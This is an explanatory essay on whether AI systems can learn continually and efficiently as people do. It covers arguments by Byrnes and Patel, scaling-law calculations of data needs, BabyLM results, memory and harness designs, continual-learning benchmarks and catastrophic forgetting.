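Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a more technical argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He imagines a deep Q network, a type of program from 2013 that learns Atari games by trial and error. It starts with random weights and improves at Breakout over a million steps. Meanwhile, a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, learns to predict each of the Q network's moves. The experimenter then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play. Byrnes asks whether it would keep improving as the Q network did.

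Byrnes thinks a transformer trained to imitate a game-playing learner would not copy its learning. The learner improved through a long series of changes to its weights, each building on earlier ones. The transformer's weights are frozen, so it can change only its activations, the temporary values it computes while running. No practical network could reproduce millions of successive weight changes this way, so the transformer would only copy the learner's play at some stage. A computer with unlimited power could try every possible program until it found the original learning method, but a real one finds only the transformer that fits the data best.

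He applies this to people, arguing that an LLM can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying an established branch of mathematics, because its training text includes writing by people at both stages. But he thinks it can't imitate the learning that takes Joe from one stage to the other, or at least not well enough to keep learning in a field that nobody has written about.

The best objection comes from a commenter on the post, who points out that a language model doesn't have to do all its learning in one step. It can write notes to itself, read them back and build on them, and its stored activations for earlier text then do the same job as changed weights. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which developers train a model on text without any linear algebra, then put a linear algebra textbook in its context window. He predicts that the model would be unable to solve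 tricky problems that go beyond the book. Each idea in the subject depends on several others, and the model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, too few in his view to work through the whole chain. He says writing notes would not help, because notes only make the textbook longer and the model reads them with the same unchanged weights.

The commenter agrees that current models would fail this test but thinks further scaling could change that. In particular, reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, so that later steps start from a better understanding. Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment, which would mean training a large model from scratch on carefully filtered text, so his claim that understanding has to be in the weights is still a reasoned guess.

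Byrnes concludes only that a model won't pick up lifelong learning merely by training on the writings of people who had it. He warns readers not to infer that LLMs can't possibly scale to superintelligence, and he leaves open whether developers could wrap an LLM in software that updates its weights as it works. In that case the learning would come from the added software, not from imitation. Reinforcement learning isn't imitation either, so his argument doesn't rule it out.

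### Work that nobody can replay

In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that RLVR needs tasks that a program can score and that developers can replay thousands of times. He calls the second property grindability.

Patel's evidence is the slow progress of AI at using ordinary computer programs. It is easy to check whether an order went through on a shopping site, so by the usual account models should have improved at this as fast as they did at programming. But a developer can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Someone first has to build copies of the shop, the email program and the chat program, which so far has taken a lot of labour. Patel acknowledges other causes, so the comparison with programming supports his argument but doesn't prove it. Models see much less good visual data than text during pretraining,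 and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens of the context window. He also expects the problem to fade once AI systems can build the copies themselves.

Politics, litigation and building a company don't allow even that. Take litigation, with invented numbers. An AI lawyer can bring either one broad claim or three narrow ones, and the narrow claims would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. If the lawyer learns only from wins and losses, the number of cases needed with each approach, for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, is about

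(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

or roughly 3,100 cases in all. A programming model might make that many attempts in an afternoon. A lawsuit can take two years, and after the verdict nobody can return to the first day, change the claim and keep the judge, the witnesses and the opposing lawyers the same. By the time the last verdicts came in, the law might have changed as well.

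A good human lawyer learns from each case instead of waiting for 3,100 verdicts. She notices which question made the judge impatient and when the other side began to talk about a settlement, and she changes her approach in the next case. Patel thinks AI will need to learn this way, from scarce and ambiguous experience that no program can score, because in many fields the relevant information exists in no other form.

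His argument is weaker for litigation than for some of his other examples. A single AI system working for thousands of law firms could encounter 3,100 cases in a year, far more than any lawyer does in a career. But the 1948 Texas Senate race that Lyndon Johnson won happened only once, and wider use of an AI system would not give it a thousand more such races to learn from. Founding a rocket company in 2002 was similar.

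AI companies are betting that their models won't need such practice. As Patel describes their view, a model that trains on millions of replayable tasks will acquire general skills, such as making a plan, recovering from mistakes and learning quickly within a session. It could then give Johnson better advice than his own judgement did, without having practised on a single election. Patel calls this an open empirical question, and he has only indirect evidence against the companies' view. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told him that models may do worse when they handle longer contexts than they trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that skill at short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long ones, though he acknowledges that he is reading a lot into a remark about context length.

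In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he also argues from what AI companies buy. Many suppliers sell them exercises that teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. If a human-like learner were close, he says, this approach would be doomed, since such a learner could pick up Excel by itself. But a company that expected a much better learner in five years would still want a product that could use Excel in the meantime, so its purchases are weak evidence of what it believes is possible.

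A system might get around the lack of replays by rehearsing in its own simulation. Patel says that EfficientZero, a game-playing program, would probably beat a human novice if each had two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, because it plays dozens of simulated games internally for every step in the real one. Sutton and Javed would approve, since they object to simulators that people build, not to ones that an agent builds and corrects from its own experience. But a courtroom is far harder to simulate than an Atari game, and an agent that simulated its judge badly would learn to persuade the simulated judge rather than the real one.

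### The capability reply and "The Bitter Lesson"

One reply to all five arguments is that the human brain is only one route to general intelligence, just as birds' wings are only one way to fly. Humans have to learn on the job because they are born knowing almost nothing about it. A system that has already absorbed most of what people have written down, and has practised on millions of tasks, may have much less left to learn. On this view, the deficits that worry Patel are temporary. He describes optimists who expect more training to overcome them, as computing power overcame problems in language processing that researchers had once thought fundamental.

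Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, answered Patel in August 2025 in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. In his opinion, existing systems already are AGI, so the remaining question is whether the lack of continual learning is a bottleneck on further progress. He argues that continual learning as Patel describes it does not matter for the path that AI is on. He thinks researchers will eventually solve it, but that their work will produce a new type of AI, separate from the steady improvement of LLM-based systems. Lambert and Sutskever both think that a machine that learned like a person would be a different kind of system from today's, but they disagree about how far today's kind can go without human-like learning.

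People who make the capability reply can cite Sutton's famous 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton recently summarised it as advice not to be distracted by human knowledge, and to concentrate on methods that scale with computation, such as search and learning. For decades, AI researchers had built their own ideas about chess, speech or vision into their programs, and simpler methods with more computing power kept overtaking them. People can easily extend the lesson to argue that a researcher who insists on copying the hippocampus, or a toddler's way of exploring a toy, is also building in a human idea about how minds work, and ought to scale up the methods that already succeed.

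Sutton himself thinks that LLMs, because they scale with human input, are the kind of method his essay "The Bitter Lesson" warned against. He told Sequoia Capital that they are both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They made it possible to use enormous amounts of computation, but they depend on what people have written, and the internet is finite and much smaller than the world.

The essay can't be used to settle the dispute, because both sides favour methods that scale with computation and disagree about which methods those are. RLVR, for example, turns computing power into skill through millions of attempts, as Sutton would recommend, but people design most of the tasks. If AI systems took over the design, as Patel expects for common software, much of Sutton's objection would no longer apply to work done on a computer. It would still apply to things that no one can simulate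 properly, and Sutton's examples of these are what other people are thinking and the wear in a robot's motors.

"The Bitter Lesson" also poses a problem for some of Sutton's allies. System M, with its fixed rules for when to explore and when to plan, looks like a human theory of the mind built into a machine. Dupoux and his co-authors partly avoid the problem by using their evolutionary search to find the rules, so that people would design only the environments and the measure of success.

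### What fixed systems have achieved

Systems with fixed weights have already done things that once seemed to need human-like learning. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, uses software tasks, some of which take a skilled person eight hours or more. The person has to navigate unfamiliar code and respond to test results. One of Byrnes's critics says that ten years ago he would probably have been convinced that no transformer could ever do this, because it involves some learning.

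Byrnes replies that a model can do such tasks without learning anything new. One widely used collection of training text contains about two billion lines of code, which would take a person 100 years to read, day and night. Someone who had read it all, he says, could complete an eight-hour task just by recombining what they already knew. This is plausible, but he concedes a good deal to the capability view, because if enough preparation makes learning unnecessary for a full day of skilled work, the fact that people learn on the job does not show that a machine has to.

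Mathematics suits such systems even better, because software can check many answers and proofs, and a model can attempt the same problem any number of times. Olympiad problems were an early example of what models could do with knowledge stored in their weights. The results in programming and mathematics are strong evidence against the view that difficult reasoning in itself requires human-like learning, but much weaker evidence against Patel's argument, which predicts rapid progress in these fields.

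Byrnes also distinguishes between solving mathematical problems and inventing mathematical concepts. He says mathematicians seem to agree that LLMs, despite their impressive achievements, have not come up with useful new conceptual frameworks. This evidence is second-hand and could be out of date within months, but the distinction is useful for judging which results would challenge his view. If a model solved a long-open problem using known ideas, that would show how far recombination can go and still be compatible with his claims. A new concept that other mathematicians adopted and built on would be hard for him to explain, particularly if the model had developed it over many steps with its weights unchanged.

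Success at mathematics supports the companies' bet in fields where work is hard to check only if the skills carry over to those fields. Byrnes says it is widely agreed that models are more likely to fail in unusual private codebases, which are full of connected details that appear nowhere on the internet. He takes this as a sign that real understanding comes almost entirely from pretraining. Patel's account would also explain these failures, since no developer has built exercises for those codebases, and so would Sutskever's, since the models would be generalising badly. A more informative test would be to give a model a long project in a field that its developer had not prepared it for, and where nobody can replay the work or score it automatically.

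## How much more data do machines need than people, and can scale make up for it?

A person hears and reads about 200 million words before adulthood, by Dwarkesh Patel's estimate in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, which he published in June 2026. He assumes 2,000 words an hour, and over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years that comes to 210 million. (Tokens are slightly shorter than words on average, but the difference is too small to matter here.) He puts the training data of a frontier model at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls this close to a millionfold difference. The division gives a wide range:

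| Training data | Multiple of 200 million |
|---|---|
| 10 trillion tokens | 50,000 |
| 15 trillion (Llama 3) | 75,000 |
| 100 trillion | 500,000 |
| 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |

Only a model in the upper part of Patel's range uses a million times as much data as a person, and 50,000 times is a safer starting point. His figure for people may also be too high. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023) cites an estimate that children encounter two to seven million words a year, which would be 36 to 126 million over 18 years. That would widen the gap by a factor of at most about six.

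One of Patel's examples from outside language is driving. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel says Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of experience with moving objects. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, so his claim implies 93 million to 930 million hours of driving data. He does not give the companies' actual totals. The two learners also have to meet different standards, since nobody would put a driver with 20 hours of practice in charge of a whole city's taxis.

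His other example is that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while AI systems still can't do complex, open-ended tasks after millions of hours of demonstrations. A million hours is about ten childhoods of waking time, so if a lifetime of using one's hands counts as practice, the gap in data is much smaller than for language. But that ratio understates how much more data AI systems would need, because they still can't do the tasks.

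All these figures compare the amount of data developers used with the amount people received. They don't show the minimum a machine needs, because a company that can get more data cheaply has little reason to use less.

### Evolution, the senses and breadth

One objection to the comparison is that evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, which could count as a very long pretraining. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the results of such training. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins. A personal post on Wellesley College's computer science site gives about 700 megabytes, roughly the size of three billion DNA letters at two bits each. A model with 5 trillion weights, Patel's estimate for the frontier, takes up 10 terabytes at two bytes per weight, about 14,000 times the 700-megabyte figure. Genes also don't differ according to which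 language a child will speak, so they can't contain the vocabulary or grammar of any particular language.

The genome is too small to hold a large store of knowledge, but it could hold a good method of learning. Patel thinks evolution found the right settings and internal goals for learning, while the equivalent of training the weights still happens within a lifetime. The genome could also hold a few innate constraints. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that children could not work out grammar from what they hear unless they were born with constraints on which grammars to consider. If that is correct, evolution explains part of the human advantage, but an AI developer would still need to discover something equivalent or keep paying for the extra data.

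Another objection is that people learn from much more than words. Patel accepts that sight, sound and touch might bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If the total is 100 billion, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens gets only 100 times as much data as a person. He answers that blind and deaf people miss much of this input and have the same general intelligence as everyone else. This is good evidence that neither sight nor hearing is essential, but weaker evidence that sensory experience as a whole adds little, since a blind person still hears, touches and moves around, and a deaf person still sees.

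Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. He gives no measurements, and a deaf child in a family of fluent signers may see about as much language as other children hear.

The comparison may also be unfair because a frontier model learns law, medicine, dozens of languages and most programming tools, while a person learns a small part of this. If Llama 3 learned as much as 1,000 people with completely different specialities, a generous but arbitrary number, its 15 trillion tokens would come to 15 billion per speciality, still 75 times what a person gets. Breadth could plausibly account for a large part of the gap.

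Patel's best reply is that models need far more training than people to learn one more skill, even after pretraining has given them a general education. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and scoring guides, even for tasks such as turning old documents into polished Word files. In reinforcement learning, a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at an exercise that a student would do once or twice. Neither evolution nor breadth easily explains this gap, though some of the extra training may serve to make the model reliable in rare cases rather than to teach it the basics.

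### Models trained on a child's share of words

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by giving a model roughly as much language as a child gets and testing what it learns. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition held since 2023, limits the training data for language models to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. According to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), 100 million words is meant to match the amount of language an English-speaking child hears and reads by about age 12.

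The main test of grammar, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model scores a point if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing gives 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the competition's results and related experiments. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual human judges score close to 90%, and the majority vote of 20 judges scores 96%.

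The gap is larger than it looks, because children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words. The winning model also had advantages that children don't. It went through its text several times, and only about a tenth of that text was speech to children. A much larger language model had written a third of it, so the winning model may have benefited indirectly from the larger model's enormous training set. A plain GPT-2 network, which predicts each next word as most commercial LLMs do, scored 75% after training on 100 million words.

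After training on 10 million words, GPT-2 scored 65% on the rarer constructions that linguists discuss when they argue for innate grammar. It did little better than chance at forming questions correctly, and increasing the training text to 50 million words did not help.

The BabyLM results are therefore mixed. On everyday grammar, a model comes fairly close to human performance with no more than a few times as much text as a child needs. This suggests that frontier models need most of their trillions of tokens for other things, including knowledge of the world. On some harder grammar, models of this kind are well behind people, and modest increases in data don't close the gap. Bazin and colleagues also found that training on speech to children rather than Wikipedia made no consistent difference, which they take as a sign that models and children learn differently.

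Adding pictures has not helped so far either. The competition's organisers added a track for models that learn from images as well as text, but Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that such models remain difficult to train. These networks may simply be bad at using images, so the result doesn't show that children gain nothing from seeing what people are talking about.

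### How much data would a bigger model save?

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain is larger than any current model. It has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If one synapse corresponds to one weight, the brain is about 20 times the size of Patel's 5-trillion-weight model. Perhaps a model only needs to be as large as the brain to learn as efficiently as a person.

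Patel tests this idea with a formula that researchers at DeepMind published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla scaling law after a model they trained according to their results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the average penalty for bad predictions. N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. A, B, a and b are constants estimated from more than 400 training runs. The middle term is the loss due to limited model size, and the last term is the loss due to limited data. The following four steps calculate the most data that a larger model could save.

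1. Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to N × D, so with a fixed budget, a model with 1% more weights gets 1% less data. At the best split, a small shift either way gains as much as it loses, which means that a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b.
2. The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the two add up to (1 + b/a)·B/D^b.
3. With unlimited weights, the size term disappears. A smaller amount of data, D′, then gives the same loss as before if B/D′^b = (1 + b/a)·B/D^b.
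4. Rearranging gives D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

With the published values, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, making the model infinitely large would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 8.5, which still leaves more than a tenth of the original amount.

The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a figure in the original paper. They found that DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early and that rounding had made the errors worse. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (*Skaling*, 2026) changed the formula by raising the sum of the size and data terms to a power k, so the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model. k cancels out of the derivation, so the same expression applies to their exponents.

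| Source of the exponents | a | b | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla law | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, published set of runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, their own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

Patel's claim that the conclusion would be much the same with other constants holds for those in the table, but not for all possible constants, because the result is very sensitive to b. If a and b were equal, the saving would be 2^(1/b), so a b of 0.064 would close a gap of 50,000. No fit in the table has a b anywhere near that value.

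A finite increase in model size saves less data. With the original constants, a model 20 times larger, about the size of the brain by Patel's count, would need 4.5 times less data.

The derivation starts from a model with the best balance between size and data, but companies often train smaller models on much more data because they are cheaper to run. Llama 3 was trained on about 214 tokens per weight, roughly ten times the usual recommendation of 20, so it has more to gain from extra size. Making it larger could reduce the data it needs by a factor of at most about 15 using the original constants, or about 33 using those of Besiroglu and colleagues. Even the larger reduction would only narrow its data gap with a person from 75,000-fold to about 2,300-fold.

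These are extrapolations far outside the range of the experiments, and the formula is least reliable for very large models with very little data. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five such runs because their losses were far higher than the formula could explain. The formula also assumes that no text is repeated. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that when models train repeatedly on the same text, a shortage of data hurts larger models more, which the Chinchilla formula does not allow for. Both findings suggest that 8.5 is too optimistic for ordinary training.

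The constants describe one family of networks trained in one way, so they don't limit what better learning methods could do. A different method might have a different curve. Patel concludes that people are on a different curve, and the calculation supports him as far as size alone is concerned.

### Better training methods

Developers have had little reason to look for methods that save data, but this is changing. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimate that web text grows by 3% a year, while computing power for pretraining grows fourfold a year. They asked how well a model could do with unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens of data, which is also Patel's figure for a person's first 18 years.

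With standard settings, making the model larger eventually made it worse. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million because it memorised its training text. The researchers prevented this with a penalty on large weights, up to 30 times stronger than usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that standard training would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best result of these methods, even with unlimited computing power. In a separate experiment on mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than standard training did with 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold improvement.

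Xu and colleagues also trained the model to predict text after some of the preceding words had been hidden, and they estimate that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times the data. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) claims that a group of models with 18 billion weights in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on ten times as many.

These gains overlap, so they can't simply be multiplied. They also come from small experiments, although Kim and colleagues predict that theirs will hold with more data. Still, changes in method have already saved about as much data as an infinitely large model would save under the Chinchilla formula. Part of the gap between models and people therefore comes from how developers chose to train when text was plentiful. But even after a tenfold improvement, frontier models would still need 5,000 times as much data as people.

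### When inefficient training pays

People who hold the capability view can accept all these numbers and ask why they matter. As Patel himself points out, an AI company can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. The cost of each use is

F/n + c

where F is the cost of training the skill, n the number of times customers use it, and c the cost of running the model each time. If a person charges h for the same task, the model is cheaper once n exceeds F/(h − c).

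Sample efficiency hardly affects the price of common work, because the training cost is spread over many uses. Suppose a skill costs $100 million to train and $1 per use to run, and a person charges $40 for the same work. The model becomes cheaper after about 2.6 million uses. Over a billion uses, the average cost including training is $1.10, so a human-like learner that cut the training cost to zero would save only another ten cents per use.

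If customers need the skill only 10,000 times, each use costs $10,001. To compete with a person, the developer would have to make training about 250 times cheaper. Many specialised tasks may each be too rare to justify their own training programme, even if together they make up a large part of the economy.

Sometimes money does not help because the data don't exist. Suppose a company has an unusual billing system that produces 200 difficult disputes a year. If a model needs 50,000 examples to learn to settle them, collecting enough will take 250 years, while an employee who needs 20 will be ready in about five weeks. Other companies' disputes might help if their systems are similar, and the developer could invent artificial ones if somebody understood the system well enough to check them. Where neither is possible, the number of customers makes no difference. Patel's point about tasks nobody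 can replay is hard to answer with more computing power for much the same reason.

The cost argument is therefore strongest for work that is common, stable and well documented. For other work, AI companies hope to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers find a more efficient way to learn. Patel thinks it is an open question whether systems that learn so inefficiently could do that.

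### Efficient learning within a session

The billing example assumes that the model has to learn through training. The company could instead put 20 settled disputes into the context window and ask the model to handle the next one. A model can have very poor sample efficiency during training and still learn well from a few examples within a session. Patel's comparison of token counts measures only sample efficiency during training.

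The BabyLM results suggest that current models need to train on a large amount of text before they can learn reliably from a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues looked into testing the competition's models on some tasks by prompting alone, with no worked examples and no fine-tuning, but concluded that training on so little text does not produce reliable in-context learning. They cite earlier research which found that induction heads, the network components responsible for this ability, develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. By Patel's estimate, that is 12 to 25 times the language a person encounters before adulthood.

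This is a better argument for the capability view than spreading the cost of each skill separately. A developer could pay for inefficient training once and get a model that then learns efficiently, within the limits of its context window. Such a model could learn to handle billing disputes from 20 examples instead of 50,000.

The efficiency of learning from a few examples is still hard to measure, because the examples may only trigger something the model already learned in training. A model that picks up a client's report format from two samples may have been trained on thousands of similar formats. A fair test needs material that did not exist when training ended and that differs from the training data in more than surface details.

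## Can a model learn a job after its training has ended?

Suppose a weekly interview podcast uses an AI system to edit its episodes. The owner wants small talk cut, technical digressions left in, and most pauses shortened, but not the pause before a guest answers a personal question. She has never written these rules down, and she notices some of them only when an edit annoys her. A human editor would make many mistakes in the first month but few by the sixth. The AI model's weights don't change while it works, so the people who run the system have to store what it learns from her corrections outside the weights or train the model again.

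### Four ways to teach an editor

The simplest method is to keep everything in the context window. The transcript of a two-hour episode is roughly 24,000 tokens, and adding the edited version and the owner's comments might bring it to 60,000. Six months of weekly episodes would then total 1.56 million tokens, which fits in a two-million-token window. According to Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay, optimists about long context hope to do this with jobs in general. If an employee needs six months to become useful, they would make the window long enough to hold six months of work. This method keeps all of the text available to the model, including exactly which pause it cut and what the owner said about it.

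The main drawback is the memory required. At Llama 3's 320 kilobytes per token, the six months would take up about 500 gigabytes, more than three times the size of that model's weights, and each client would need a separate store. Several newer designs need much less memory, but the window would still be full in the eighth month. A transcript also leaves out faces and tone of voice. Video would include them, but at a million tokens an hour, one two-hour episode would fill the window.

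When a model's context window fills up, the system can summarise the older part and discard the original. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do this automatically. Both are harnesses, software that runs a model, selects what goes into its context and carries out its actions. A summary takes up very little space. But the model has to choose what to keep before the next episode arrives, so the summary can include "shorten pauses" and leave out the exception that the owner mentioned once in March.

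Notes in a searchable database are also cheap to store, and the owner can read and correct them, but finding the right ones is difficult. *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) shows that old and new experiences compete during the search, so the bottleneck moves from the weights to the memory. If the owner changes her mind about small talk in May, the system may still find the note from January.

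Writing good notes is also hard. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compares notes that a model revises as tasks arrive with notes that it writes from the whole batch at once. The continually revised notes scored 17 to 38 points lower. A podcast editor can't wait for the whole batch, because episodes come out one at a time. But the system could keep the original record and occasionally rewrite its notes from scratch, which would again require some of the extra storage.

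Patel's more basic objection is that notes can't pass on a skill. He imagines a student who tries the saxophone once, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to another student who has never played. The comparison understates how much notes can teach an editing assistant, which already knows how to edit and mostly needs to learn preferences that its owner could put into words. It fits better where the owner can't explain her taste, for example in the rhythm of a conversation.

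*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) makes a similar point in terms of the brain's two memory systems. It describes stored notes as the fast half of learning and argues that models still need the slow half, which turns single experiences into lasting knowledge.

Fine-tuning could supply the slow half. A developer could train one layer on thousands of professionally edited podcasts, another on a few hundred episodes from the podcast network that owns the show, and a last one on this owner's 26 episodes. A common technique, low-rank adaptation, leaves a large matrix of the original weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, or 67 million weights, two thin matrices of width 16 contain only 262,000 numbers. The podcast network can store such a layer for each show and swap them as needed, and the model no longer has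 to reread the lessons before every edit.

The layer with the most data provides the least specific training. The base model has probably already learned what most podcast editors do, but not the owner's taste. It would have to learn that from 26 episodes, by a method that often needs thousands of examples. The developer also has to repeat the last layer when the owner's taste changes, and all three layers when it moves to a new base model.

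### Measuring what experience adds

A system that edits well in month six may have learned from the owner, or it may have been a good editor from the start. To separate the two, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run each system twice on the same series of problems. In one run it keeps its history, and in the other it starts fresh every time. Their measure of learning is

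gain = (R_history − R_fresh) / (R_max − R_fresh)

where R_history and R_fresh are the average rewards in the two runs and R_max is the highest average reward possible. If a system scores 0.40 fresh and 0.55 with its history, out of a maximum of 1, its gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. In other words, experience has closed a quarter of the distance between where it started and a perfect score.

The benchmark has six tasks: software engineering, monitoring radio signals, forecasting disease outbreaks, querying a database, playing poker and predicting sales. Each contains a pattern that a system can discover only by doing the work. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries for each question, and its reward is the share of queries it leaves unused. Table and column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but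 in dollars elsewhere. An agent that works this out early can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through, a migration renames the tables and changes some formats, so the agent has to notice that part of what it learned is out of date.

The table gives some of the results.

| Method | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
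| Claude Code, which compresses old context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad that the model keeps itself | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE, which maintains a "playbook" of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model keeps itself | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

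Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history in the context window works better than dedicated memory systems. That holds for the notepad and for ACE, which cost the most and gained little. But Mem0 matched full context on gain with the same model, and Claude Code's result is within the margin of error of the best one. The benchmark also suits full context, because each task has only tens of problems and the history often fits in the window. It doesn't test what happens when the history no longer fits, as would happen with the podcast in its eighth month.

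The gains behind this average varied widely between tasks. Claude Code's gain was 65.1% in sales prediction, whereas the best overall system learned very little in poker, software engineering or the disease studies. Experts had judged the pattern in the disease studies learnable, but the systems seem to have followed misleading correlations. The systems often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback. An editor with this fault might conclude after two episodes that the owner hates all pauses, and keep cutting them no matter how often she complained.

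Even the best system missed about three quarters of what it could have gained. That gap is measured against a perfect result, which a human worker wouldn't reach either. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. None of the systems updated its weights, so the results can't show whether doing so would have helped.

Whether experience helps also depends on how much one task has in common with another. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, build sequences in which later tasks reuse parts of earlier ones, such as a piece of code or a finding from a search. They contrast these with ordinary sequences, which offer no guarantee of anything to reuse. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), this kind of benchmark can distinguish three things:

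- what a system picks up on its first pass through the tasks;
- what it can reuse once its memory is frozen;
- what it can transfer to tasks held back from the sequence.

Differences between memory designs were clear on the planned sequences but mostly hidden on the ordinary ones. On ordinary and held-back tasks, the gains from memory were often small, and memory sometimes made an agent worse. Real work falls somewhere between the two kinds of sequence. For example, interviews are alike in some ways, but a lesson from interviewing a novelist may be wrong for interviewing a physicist.

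In October 2026, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) added a larger test based on office work, in which an agent must pass each level to unlock the next. It, too, identifies continual learning as a key challenge for current harnesses.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning over a much shorter period. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. A player gets an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to play it to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI model at release scored 0.5%.

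*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports two scores for the model. It scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing context. The foundation treats 62.7% as the score to use when comparing companies' models.

The 37-point gap comes from the software, not a change in the weights. In both cases the model had to learn the rules within the session because nobody had told it them. Its success depended partly on whether the harness kept the useful part of that experience in the model's context. If the record of an early move disappears, the model may have to rediscover the same rule, as the editor would after a bad summary. The learning therefore took place in the model and its context together, so neither score measures the ability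 of the weights alone.

The model also matters, even with a good harness. *SCLATE* (2026) compares ten models in three harnesses and finds that they differ widely in how well they use the same harness and memory. It recommends testing the model, harness and memory together, which fits the capability view. But each ARC-AGI-3 game is short and separate from the next, so a near-perfect score shows that the product can learn quickly within a game and is only weak evidence about what it would remember after six months with one podcast.

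### Why a new lesson can damage an old one

The alternative to managing an ever longer record is to put the lessons into the weights, which risks catastrophic forgetting. A network with two weights can show how this happens. Its first input is 1 if there is a long pause and 0 if there isn't. Its second is 1 if the host has just asked a personal question and 0 otherwise. The network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. It keeps the pause if the total is positive and cuts it if the total is negative.

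The network trains first on emotional interviews, where both inputs are 1 and the correct output is +1. Both weights start at zero and rise to 0.5, which gives the correct output, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The network then trains only on technical interviews, where the inputs are 1 and 0 and the correct output is −1. Because the second input is 0, training changes only the first weight, from 0.5 to −1. On an emotional interview, the network now outputs −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so it cuts the pause it had learned to keep.

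The network could have learned both lessons, because weights of −1 and 2 give the right answer in each case. Alternating between the two kinds of interview would have moved it towards those weights. After one more round of each, its output for the emotional interview would be 0.25, which is on the correct side of zero, and the remaining error would halve with every further round. This is why replaying old examples alongside new ones works, and the mixing that the brain seems to do between hippocampus and cortex may help in the same way. But replay requires keeping the old examples, which gets harder as the number of tasks grows.

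For decades, researchers who studied continual learning focused on keeping networks from forgetting what they had already learned. In May 2026, Andrew Lampinen argued in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that this was the wrong problem. Researchers had mostly tested small networks, some with only a few layers, on long series of tasks. Larger networks forget less, partly because different tasks tend to change different weights. Pretrained networks also forget less than those that start from random weights, and this advantage grows with network size.

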